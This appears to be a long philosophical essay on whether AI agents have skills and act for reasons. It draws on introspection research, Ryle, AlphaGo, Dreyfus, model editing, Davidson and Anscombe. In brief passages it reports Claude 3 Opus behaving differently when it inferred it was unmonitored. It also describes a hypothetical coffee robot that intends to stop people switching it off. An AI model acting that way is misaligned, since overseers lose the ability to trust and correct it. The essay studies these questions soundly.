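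Arsal and colleagues also doubt that Beilock and Carr measured what the golfers had been thinking. Someone who writes instructions for a friend may draw on old lessons, leave out what seems obvious, or forget details before she starts writing. In Arsal and colleagues' own experiment, 52 golfers said their thoughts aloud while they putted. The more skilled half voiced more thoughts than the less skilled half, and both voiced more when the putt was harder. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke, so the extra thoughts were presumably about other things, such as planning the putt. Skilled golfers evidently have thoughts to report, but we can't infer much from the number of thoughts about whether they controlled the stroke. A golfer may know exactly where she is aiming the ball without knowing how she moves her arms to send it there.

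### Reasons for choices

People who ask an agent to explain itself are usually more interested in its choices than in its movements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are often wrong about what caused their choices, too. In one of their studies, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it had made a difference.

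The shoppers may still have been right about their motivating reasons. Someone might have felt the stockings from left to right, thought the last pair seemed softest, and chosen it because of that. Its position would explain why it seemed softest, and her only mistake would be to deny that position had any influence. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

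They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is harder to explain in this way. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically realised within 45 seconds that they could turn it into a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

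Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the real one. This gives the right answer when the real cause is obvious. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would influence ratings.

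| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for privileged access, an agent's ability to learn about itself in a way outside observers cannot. It could apply to an AI agent as easily as to a person.

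Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistics. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares averages for only five facts, so a figure like .11 or −.31 is very imprecise, and averages can't show whether the readers most influenced by the coffee knew that they were.

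### Choice blindness

Evidence about groups also can't establish that any particular shopper was wrong about herself. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but nobody was continuing its experiments. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

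People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% counting those they later claimed to have noticed. Most explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as the choices they had. Some cited features that only the new face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a switch.

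The effect occurs with food and drink as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but it is less clear what they show about ordinary choices. Someone who has forgotten which face she picked may look at the photograph in her hand and describe what she likes about it. If she does the same when nobody has switched the photographs, her answer may well be correct, because she is looking at the face that attracted her. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports are the ones we need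 to argue for. The similarity between explanations for switched and unswitched photographs is compatible with this, but we would also expect it if people had lost track of their choice.

### What people can report accurately

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can accurately voice the thoughts they are attending to while they do a task. If asked afterwards for a cause or a general method, they may have to infer the answer because they never attended to it. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, cited by Arsal and colleagues, found that thinking aloud doesn't significantly affect people's accuracy, whereas explaining what they are doing changes their performance. This is a good reason to distrust answers to many "why" questions, but it doesn't explain why the catchers misdescribed their gaze while attending to it.

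The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know more about their own plans than observers do. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees as the solution came to him. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image and that it may have helped. They deny only that the image was the process by which he solved the problem.

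People may also know a procedure because somebody taught it to them. Nisbett and Wilson found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had at least some idea of how they weighed different pieces of evidence, and suggested that these experts were remembering rules from their training. If so, an expert whose practice has drifted from her training might still describe what she was taught.

People's reports are generally better evidence of what they were trying to do, and what they were attending to, than of the procedure that controlled their movements. But researchers have tested claims about procedure much more thoroughly, and mostly assume that people know their goals. That assumption sometimes fails. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action.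 Still, a catcher who says she ran forwards because the ball was going to drop short is very likely right about her reason, though if she adds that she could tell from the highest point of its flight, she is almost certainly wrong.

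## Do trained AI systems have skills in the same sense?

The catchers have a skill even though they misdescribe how they use it. An AI agent could likewise explain its moves badly and still be skilled at making them. Whether it is skilled depends on how it got its ability and what it can do when circumstances change.

### Ryle's marks of skill

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish object-centred dispositions from agent-centred abilities. Fragility is an object-centred disposition. A vase is fragile even if nobody drops it, and it didn't have to do anything to become fragile. Sitting on command is an agent-centred ability. A dog has to practise to acquire it, and will gradually lose it if its owner disappears. Habits and skills are both agent-centred abilities, but they differ in three ways that Kasirzadeh and McGeer take from Ryle.

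One part of skill is continued attention and correction. People can tie their shoelaces while thinking about something else, but a mountaineer has to be ready to notice trouble even on an easy stretch. What goes wrong on one climb also changes how she does the next. Ryle says such an agent is "still learning".

Habits and skills also differ in how people acquire them. Drill, which makes the pupil repeat the same performance, is enough to form a habit. Training in a skill includes some drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement.

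The last is openness to new conditions. Nobody could list in advance all the situations that a good driver can handle. Kasirzadeh and McGeer find this puzzling, because it is hard to believe that a driver's brain already contains a response to each one. They propose that a skill is never finished. The driver can cope with so many situations because practice keeps revising the brain networks that produce her driving.

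### Why a chess program is like glass

Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply these ideas to two kinds of AI, rule-based systems and reinforcement learners. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. An early example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what the user had typed. A rule-based chess program may play well, but it will never learn to counter a strategy that keeps beating it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore compare its rules to the molecular structure of glass. They think reinforcement learners are different because they must develop their abilities by acting and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

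One of their examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They appear to confuse its parts, since they describe the "value network" as learning from expert moves and equate the "policy network" with the search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes what DeepMind did.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network to predict the moves strong human players had made in 30 million positions. The network takes a board position and gives a probability to each legal move. In positions it hadn't seen before, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The developers then made a copy and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and the algorithm made all the copy's moves in a game more likely if it won and less likely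 if it lost. After this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

The value network predicts who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each taken from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself. When the researchers had tried training it on whole human games instead, it memorised the results and was much worse at judging new positions.

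During a match, AlphaGo uses these networks to search through possible continuations. At each position in an imagined line of play, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u directs the search towards moves that a strong human might play, and shrinks for each move as the search examines it. When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often. For P, it uses the original policy network rather than the stronger copy, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves.

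Some of AlphaGo's training looks like drill. Its first policy network only learned to imitate, and in self-play a bad move in a won game earned the same credit as a good one, with no teacher to point out the difference. But the result was not a fixed routine. Kasirzadeh and McGeer admit that it is difficult to say how different kinds of feedback produce habits or skills, so the way AlphaGo was trained doesn't tell us much about which it has.

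Continued correction is a bigger problem for their argument. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the search changes only its own counts and averages, not the networks. If Lee Sedol had found a strategy that reliably won, AlphaGo could have kept losing to it until DeepMind trained it again. The same limitation is why Kasirzadeh and McGeer compared the chess program to glass. They could answer that AlphaGo, unlike the chess program, originally learned from feedback. But they accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same abilities without having practised. They say this example is misleading about living creatures, whose abilities fade without practice, but AlphaGo's abilities don't fade.

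AlphaGo does better on openness to new conditions. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so nobody could store an answer to every position. AlphaGo can manage with fixed networks because they can evaluate positions that weren't in their training data, and it can search from the current position. A system can therefore respond to an enormous range of situations without constantly revising itself, which solves the puzzle about the driver in a different way. However, a good rule-based chess program also handles new positions by searching. This ability didn't come from training, so it isn't a skill as defined here, but the contrast between the two kinds of system is less sharp than Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest.

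### Blended abilities

Kasirzadeh and McGeer don't claim that reinforcement learners have human skills. They compare the abilities of people and trained systems in four respects.

| | People | Trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | They practise in varied real situations, often with teachers who anticipate their mistakes | They learn from large amounts of data or many trials, and may rely on features nobody intended; engineers can copy the finished ability |
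| Maintenance | They get worse without practice | They stay much the same without practice |
| Reliability | They make mistakes when tired, distracted or anxious | They avoid these weaknesses, but may fail after a small change that wouldn't trouble a person |
| Adaptability | They adjust quickly, as when a driver changes cars | Simpler systems struggle outside their training; advanced ones can transfer some of what they learned, often after more training |

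Because these differences don't fit the distinction between habit and skill, Kasirzadeh and McGeer propose a third category, "blended" ability. A network might play a complex game brilliantly, which would take skill in a person, yet be as inflexible as someone acting from habit if the board size changed.

The new name doesn't explain much, but it is a useful warning that abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in a trained system. If a person drives well in heavy traffic, we can reasonably expect her to manage in a borrowed car. With a trained system, we need to test each ability separately.

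### Learning within a task

Like AlphaGo, most agents built on language models usually have fixed weights after training. But they can adapt during a task, because everything they have read and written so far is part of their input. Suppose an agent changes a program to fix a bug, and the change makes a test fail. The agent reads the error message and tries something else. Its second attempt is different because of the first one's result, although its weights haven't changed.

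If somebody then starts a new session and carries nothing over, the agent may make the same mistake again. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. Developers give agents similar aids, such as files for saving summaries of earlier work.

Someone in this condition might still be skilled. If a pianist could no longer form lasting memories but still adjusted to a stiff keyboard halfway through a concert, we would call her playing skilled, though we wouldn't expect the adjustment to improve her next concert. It seems reasonable to treat the agent the same way. Within a task, it can meet Ryle's requirement that earlier performances modify later ones, but across tasks it does so only if notes or further training preserve the correction.

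Experiments can measure how well agents correct themselves within a task. Barandiaran and Almendros cite evidence that language models do much better when asked to look for mistakes in their own output, and note that developers now often build such checks into models that reason in writing. They also warn that mistakes can accumulate when no human is watching. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent and it never notices them, it will complete fifty steps without an error only about 36% of the time.

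Language-model agents have a stronger claim to skill than AlphaGo under Pavese's idea that skilled behaviour changes when the goal changes. Anyone can tell such an agent halfway through a game to start trying to lose and see whether it does, but giving AlphaGo that goal would require rewriting part of the program.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

According to *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025), Hubert Dreyfus accepted in 1965 that computers could in principle play good chess, although he had a reputation for saying they never would. He had said, correctly, that one particular program had lost to a ten-year-old, and newspapers later reported him as saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He did call chess "uncomputable" in practice. A computer couldn't examine every continuation, and he thought experts could never turn their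 sense of which moves deserve attention into rules for a programmer.

Neural networks don't need those rules, which made them more interesting to Dreyfus. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) point out that programmers no longer need a theory of a domain, only an algorithm that lets the network acquire skill in it. They thought this fitted their account of expertise, in which experience gradually replaces the beginner's rules.

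Dreyfus and Dreyfus worried that a network might not generalise as people do. They repeat a legend in which an army trained a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs it hadn't seen, but failed on a new set taken later. All the original photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may not be true, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a documented case in which a network identified horses by a watermark on all the horse pictures in its data. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that we could just as well describe the tank network as using a different idea of what counts as the same type all along.

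Two networks can agree on every training example and still give completely different answers to new ones, while human experts tend to agree. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought this was because students of a subject begin with the same concepts, which influence everything they learn later. They suggested that networks would need a similar start. They added that a network would share our sense of similarity only if it resembled the human brain in its size, architecture, initial connections and socialization.

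This condition now looks too strong. Language models can explain jokes and translate with attention to context, though imperfectly, even though their architecture is very different from a brain's. Perhaps the enormous amount of human writing in their training partly substitutes for socialization. Martin and Williams make a related point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had records of 700,000 grandmaster games, and could favour a move because strong players had often chosen it in the same position and gone on to win. It thus used the experts' know-how without anyone having to turn it into rules, a possibility that Dreyfus's argument had overlooked.

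Martin and Williams prefer to regard such systems as partnerships between humans and machines. This describes Deep Blue's use of old games well, but it doesn't explain how AlphaGo's policy network became much better by playing against itself. AlphaGo doesn't refute the 1992 paper, because Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw no theoretical reason why networks couldn't succeed at games like chess, where human needs and social behaviour hardly matter, and Go seems to be another such game.

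### Does skill need a living body?

A more radical objection is that a language model can't be skilled because it isn't an agent at all. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions, and they illustrate them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

1. It produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane.
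2. Its own survival sets the standard by which things are good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison destroys it.
3. It is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. The bacterium swims, and isn't just carried along.

Language models don't meet the first condition because people build and maintain them. They don't meet the second because developers choose what training rewards, and nothing happens to the model if it fails. Barandiaran and Almendros think agents with memory and tools partly meet the third, since the text these agents write helps determine what they do next.

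Functionalists would reply that what matters is how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros explain this view fairly. A person who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella, and a language model can make the same inference. The model can't see the rain, but neither can she when she reads the forecast. Barandiaran and Almendros still think this view attributes agency too readily. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not, and they don't think every output of an information-processing system is an action.

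Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that language models have no skills. An accountant can be very good at her work even if her employer chose its goals and she doesn't care about them. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that she has other goals of her own, such as keeping her job, and that these give her a reason to get the sums right. But then their objection is mainly that language models have nothing at stake, and a body wouldn't be enough to change that. A robot could have cameras and arms while its engineers still decided what counted as success.

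Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought human needs matter for a different reason, which is that a network without our needs and upbringing would probably generalise in ways we find bizarre. Researchers can test this by giving such networks new cases. Barandiaran and Almendros deliberately look for something more fundamental than performance, so no amount of success at Go or programming would persuade them. Their argument may show that a language model can't care whether it does well. But if a skill is an ability that comes from training and adapts to new circumstances, it is hard to see why only a living agent could have one.

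### Tacit knowledge in a language model

If these systems have skills, intellectualists will want to know whether those skills rest on knowledge. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted tacit knowledge of a rule to require more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule, but less than a programmer writing the rule into the system.

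Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It answers "Paris" whenever a sentence asks where the Eiffel Tower is, however the sentence is worded, and "Berlin" whenever one asks about the Brandenburg Gate. It could do this in at least two ways. It might have one internal mechanism for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence and its answer separately. The answers could be identical, but only the network with the common mechanism would have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Experimenters could distinguish the two by interfering with the network. Changing the common mechanism should alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing what the network memorised for one sentence should alter only that answer.

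Davies calls this condition causal systematicity. He also requires that the inputs and outputs mean something, which is easy for a system that processes sentences. Finally, inputs with related meanings must share a property that sends them to the common mechanism. He thought neural networks couldn't meet this last requirement. A network may represent the word "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that both phrases share.

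Budding thinks it is enough for the network to represent related inputs in similar ways, as language models do, provided the same mechanism then processes those representations. The change is sensible, but similar representations don't guarantee a common mechanism, so her argument depends on what happens when researchers interfere with a real model.

Her main evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited facts inside language models. They first disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed weights there so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually changed the answers to reworded questions too, and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After a similar edit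 that placed the tower in Berlin, a model's output described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

We would expect this from a common mechanism, but Budding is right to call the evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to rewordings, and others affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not find where a model stores a fact. A successful edit might also work by overriding the original mechanism, in which case we would learn less from it about what the model knew before. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, is also an early one.

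One could look for the same kind of structure in the agent that learned the board game. If a single mechanism makes it block threats in every column, disabling that mechanism should stop it blocking anywhere. But if it has memorised hundreds of positions separately, disabling one memory should affect only that position. An agent with the single mechanism would have something like tacit knowledge that threats need blocking, and we could expect it to do better in unfamiliar positions, though it still might not be able to say why it blocks. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is knowledge, so an intellectualist would need a further argument to claim it as know-that.

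### Skill and responsibility

Kasirzadeh and McGeer are interested in skill partly because of what they call responsibility gaps. These gaps arise when an AI system makes a choice that we would normally hold a person responsible for, but holding the system responsible makes no sense and no human is closely enough connected to the choice.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that skilled people are, in a basic sense, responsible for what they do. A skilled person understands which features of a situation matter, regulates her performance accordingly, learns from criticism, and can explain herself. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether reinforcement learners could do all this. They find it plausible that reinforcement learners differ from skilled people only in degree, and that systems with sufficiently complex sensitivity to their circumstances will have to become responsive to reasons.

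Moral responsibility would also require sensitivity to moral reasons. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that AI systems might acquire this from corrective feedback, and that holding them to account could be one way to give that feedback. Many people would object that accountability is pointless if the wrongdoer can't suffer. Kasirzadeh and McGeer ask whether we want wrongdoers to suffer mainly so that they will come to care about what they did. If so, we might achieve that with an AI system in some other way, though they doubt this would satisfy everyone.

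Their claim about reasons-responsiveness is harder to accept, because they also expect a reasons-responsive system to represent its reasons explicitly. AlphaGo can respond to very subtle differences between positions, but it cannot represent any of those differences as its reason for a move. Making it more sensitive to the board would improve its play but would not give it that ability.

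## Can an AI agent act for a reason, and what does it do when it gives one?

Whether AlphaGo can act for reasons that it can't represent depends on what acting for a reason requires. Railton's fluent agents, such as the attentive host, act for reasons without having them in mind. People can also give reasons that they didn't act on. So an AI agent might be able to act for reasons or to give them without being able to do both.

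### Davidson's causal test

Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. A person can have both and still act for some other reason. For example, a woman may want light and believe that the switch will provide it, but flip the switch to signal to a neighbour. Davidson thought that wanting light is her reason only if this desire and belief caused her to flip the switch.

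Ten years later Davidson admitted that causation isn't enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that he could drop it by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

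To pass this test, the agent that learned the board game would need something that works like a belief that the opponent is about to win, and something that works like a desire to prevent it. Researchers could disable whatever tracks the threat to see whether it causes the agent to block. But the climber's problem can arise here too. Suppose nearly all the threats in training were in corners, and the agent learned to respond to any threat by going to the nearest corner. When a threat was in that corner, detecting it would cause a move that blocked it, but the agent would go to the corner even if the threat were in a middle column, so we shouldn't say that it moved there in order to block.

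AlphaGo seems to have a better claim to acting for a reason, because changing its value network's estimates of who will win would change its move in a way that makes sense, much as changing a human player's beliefs would change theirs. Many philosophers would still want more before calling anything in AlphaGo a desire.

The test is harder to apply to language models. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) doubts that researchers will be able to identify a model's beliefs and desires from its internal activity in the foreseeable future. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's work on probes, small programs that learn to detect from this activity whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes failed on changes as basic as negating the sentence. He adds that even if neuroscientists could find a person's representation of a dog being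 on a mat, they would still have to work out whether she believes it, wants it or dreads it. These are good reasons to expect Davidson's test to be hard to apply to language models, but they don't show that the models fail it.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from the question "Why are you doing that?", asked in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, so he can say why he is sawing but not why he is sawing Smith's plank. But "For no particular reason" is a good answer to the question.

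The question also fails to apply if he found out what he was doing only by observing himself. Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in his record. Anscombe thinks people's knowledge of their own intentional actions is like the shopper's list, in that it guides what they do rather than reporting it.

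A small game-playing network can't answer questions, but this doesn't settle whether it acts for a reason, because Anscombe says that a cat is stalking a bird although the cat can't tell us so. An agent built on a language model can answer, and its answer could resemble either the shopper's list or the detective's. If it writes "I'll block the corner" before it moves, that sentence becomes part of the input that produces the move. If it then moves somewhere else, we would naturally say that it made the wrong move. But if someone asks why it moved there only after the move, the agent may see from the record of the game that its counter stopped a threat, and answer that it moved there to stop the threat. It would then be in the detective's position, because anybody else with the record could have given the same answer.

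Timing isn't decisive, though, since people can often say why they did something an hour ago without working it out from evidence. To pass Anscombe's test, the agent must answer from whatever produced the move rather than by looking at the result.

### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza examine when people are morally responsible for what they do. They hold fixed the process that led to an action and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, adopts the weakest version of their test, in which an agent is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would do so.

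Weak reasons-responsiveness is a very easy test to pass. Suppose the board-game agent slides a counter into a corner in every position except those in which it can win immediately. It is weakly reasons-responsive because it would respond to one good reason to do something else, but it ignores threats. Fischer and Ravizza required more for moral responsibility. They thought the process behind an action must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern, although it needn't always act on them. They also thought the agent must take responsibility for that process as its own.

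The idea of a regular pattern is useful even where morality isn't involved. If the agent blocks threats in every column, ignores harmless counters, and leaves a threat alone when it can win first, its play follows the reasons closely. This is easier to check in an agent than in a person, because researchers can run the same network with unchanged weights on thousands of altered positions, whereas Fischer and Ravizza have to imagine what the same process would do in other circumstances.

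Sekatskaya thinks current language models already show some reasons-responsiveness. Their developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict. She compares this to commenting on a friend's mediocre novel, where there is no exact rule for being both an honest critic and a helpful friend. To find a compromise, a model has to track what its user wants, and Sekatskaya asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. She also cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus behaved quite differently when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it.

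A model can respond to the user's reasons without having reasons of its own. A satnav finds a new route when the driver changes her destination, but we don't conclude that it wants to go anywhere. The example of the novel better supports the more modest claim that the model responds to the user's reasons. If the friend mentions that she is about to pay a printer for a thousand copies, a good model's comments should become franker, and anyone can test whether they do.

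In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff rejects even this kind of talk, arguing that it is misleading to explain what AI systems do by citing their reasons, because neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows us to attribute such reasons to them. The explanation would mislead people if they took it to imply everything it would imply about a person. But "it moved there because of the threat" also helps us predict where the agent will move when the threat is somewhere else, and we would lose that help if we stopped saying it.

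### An account that needs no speech

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

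The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee may first have to get the beans and prevent people from switching it off. It intends both to have the beans and to stay on, because if either were guaranteed, it could skip the step that secures it. Safety researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals and worry about them because very different final goals can lead to the same ones.

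To make the definition precise, Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of the agent's decision, the relevant chance events and the agent's utility, together with functions that say how each depends on the others. Utility measures how good the result is for the agent, and a "setting" fixes how all the chance events turn out. Suppose that the agent follows policy A but could have followed policy B. It intended an outcome of A in certain settings if:

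expected utility of A ≤ expected utility of B, with that outcome guaranteed in those settings

There must also be no smaller set of outcomes or settings that would be enough. Without this condition, Alice's car could count as intended simply because someone listed it alongside the insurance money.

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a program that recommends videos. The program gets a utility of 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if he doesn't. The viewer is equally likely to want comedy or drama. He watches anything that matches his taste, and he watches addictive videos whatever his taste. We can compare always showing him addictive videos with always showing him comedy.

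| Policy | Utility if he wants comedy | Utility if he wants drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, with a guarantee that he watches if he wants drama | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guarantee makes the comedy policy as good as the addictive one, so the program intended to make him watch in the setting where he wants drama. If he wants comedy, he watches under either policy, so this comparison doesn't need a guarantee there. If we instead compare the addictive policy with always showing drama, the guarantee is needed only where he wants comedy. Together, the two comparisons show that the program intended to make him watch in both settings. Now suppose that addictive videos also make him lose an hour's sleep. Guaranteeing that he lost that sleep under the comedy policy too would leave that policy at 0.5, so the program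 didn't intend to keep him awake.

The program can also infer the viewer's taste from his past behaviour, so it could have shown him whatever he wanted. That policy would earn 1 without any guarantee. Getting him to watch is therefore a reason to prefer addictive videos to constant comedy, but not to videos that suit him. When someone asks why a system did something, it often helps to ask what else they think it should have done.

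None of this requires the agent to say anything. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy when circumstances change and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for it to go there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, so they did intend to get the coin. One could run a similar test in the board game by closing the corner to the opposing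 counter. If the agent still moves there, it has some reason other than keeping the opponent out.

Language models are a harder case. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a 2023 model, that the user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it said that he should chew the aspirin if he wasn't allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the same reasoning, this is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach him when it translated the instructions.

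Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. Either way, the sentence meant to guarantee an outcome also gave the model other information. Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't have this problem, so that result is much better evidence of intention than the aspirin conversation.

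The account also fits some reasons better than others. A woman may return a book because she promised to, and somebody can hold her to that promise. Treating "the promise is kept" as the outcome she intends leaves this out.

### Giving a reason as making a commitment

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we call someone's state of mind knowledge, we place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than only describing it. Robert Brandom developed this idea into a theory of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argues that a person who says "that's red" differs from a parrot that reliably says so when it sees something red, because the person has committed herself. She has to accept that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green, and other people may ask her how she knows.

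Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. Each participant keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, explains the rules with the example of a woman who signs a job offer. By signing, she may commit herself to coming to work at nine. If she also claims a travel allowance, the manager can challenge the claim, and she has to defend it or give it up.

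Suppose the board-game agent says it moved into the corner because of the opponent's threat. If this counts as giving a reason in Brandom's sense, the agent is committed to the claims that there was a threat and that threats are worth blocking. Its opponent can fairly ask why it ignored a similar threat two moves earlier. If the agent says instead that corners count double, the opponent can point out that the game has no scoring. The agent should then withdraw the claim and stop choosing corners on that basis. If it agrees but carries on as before, its answer doesn't seem to have committed it to anything.

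People can hold someone to the reason she gives for an action, even if it isn't why she acted. Suppose a corrupt Chancellor taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company, but tells the public that she wants to reduce child obesity. She has misreported her motive, but people can still cite her stated reason and ask why she exempted milkshakes. Checking whether an AI agent's stated reasons match what produced its behaviour is therefore different from checking whether the agent stands by them.

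### Putting a practice into words

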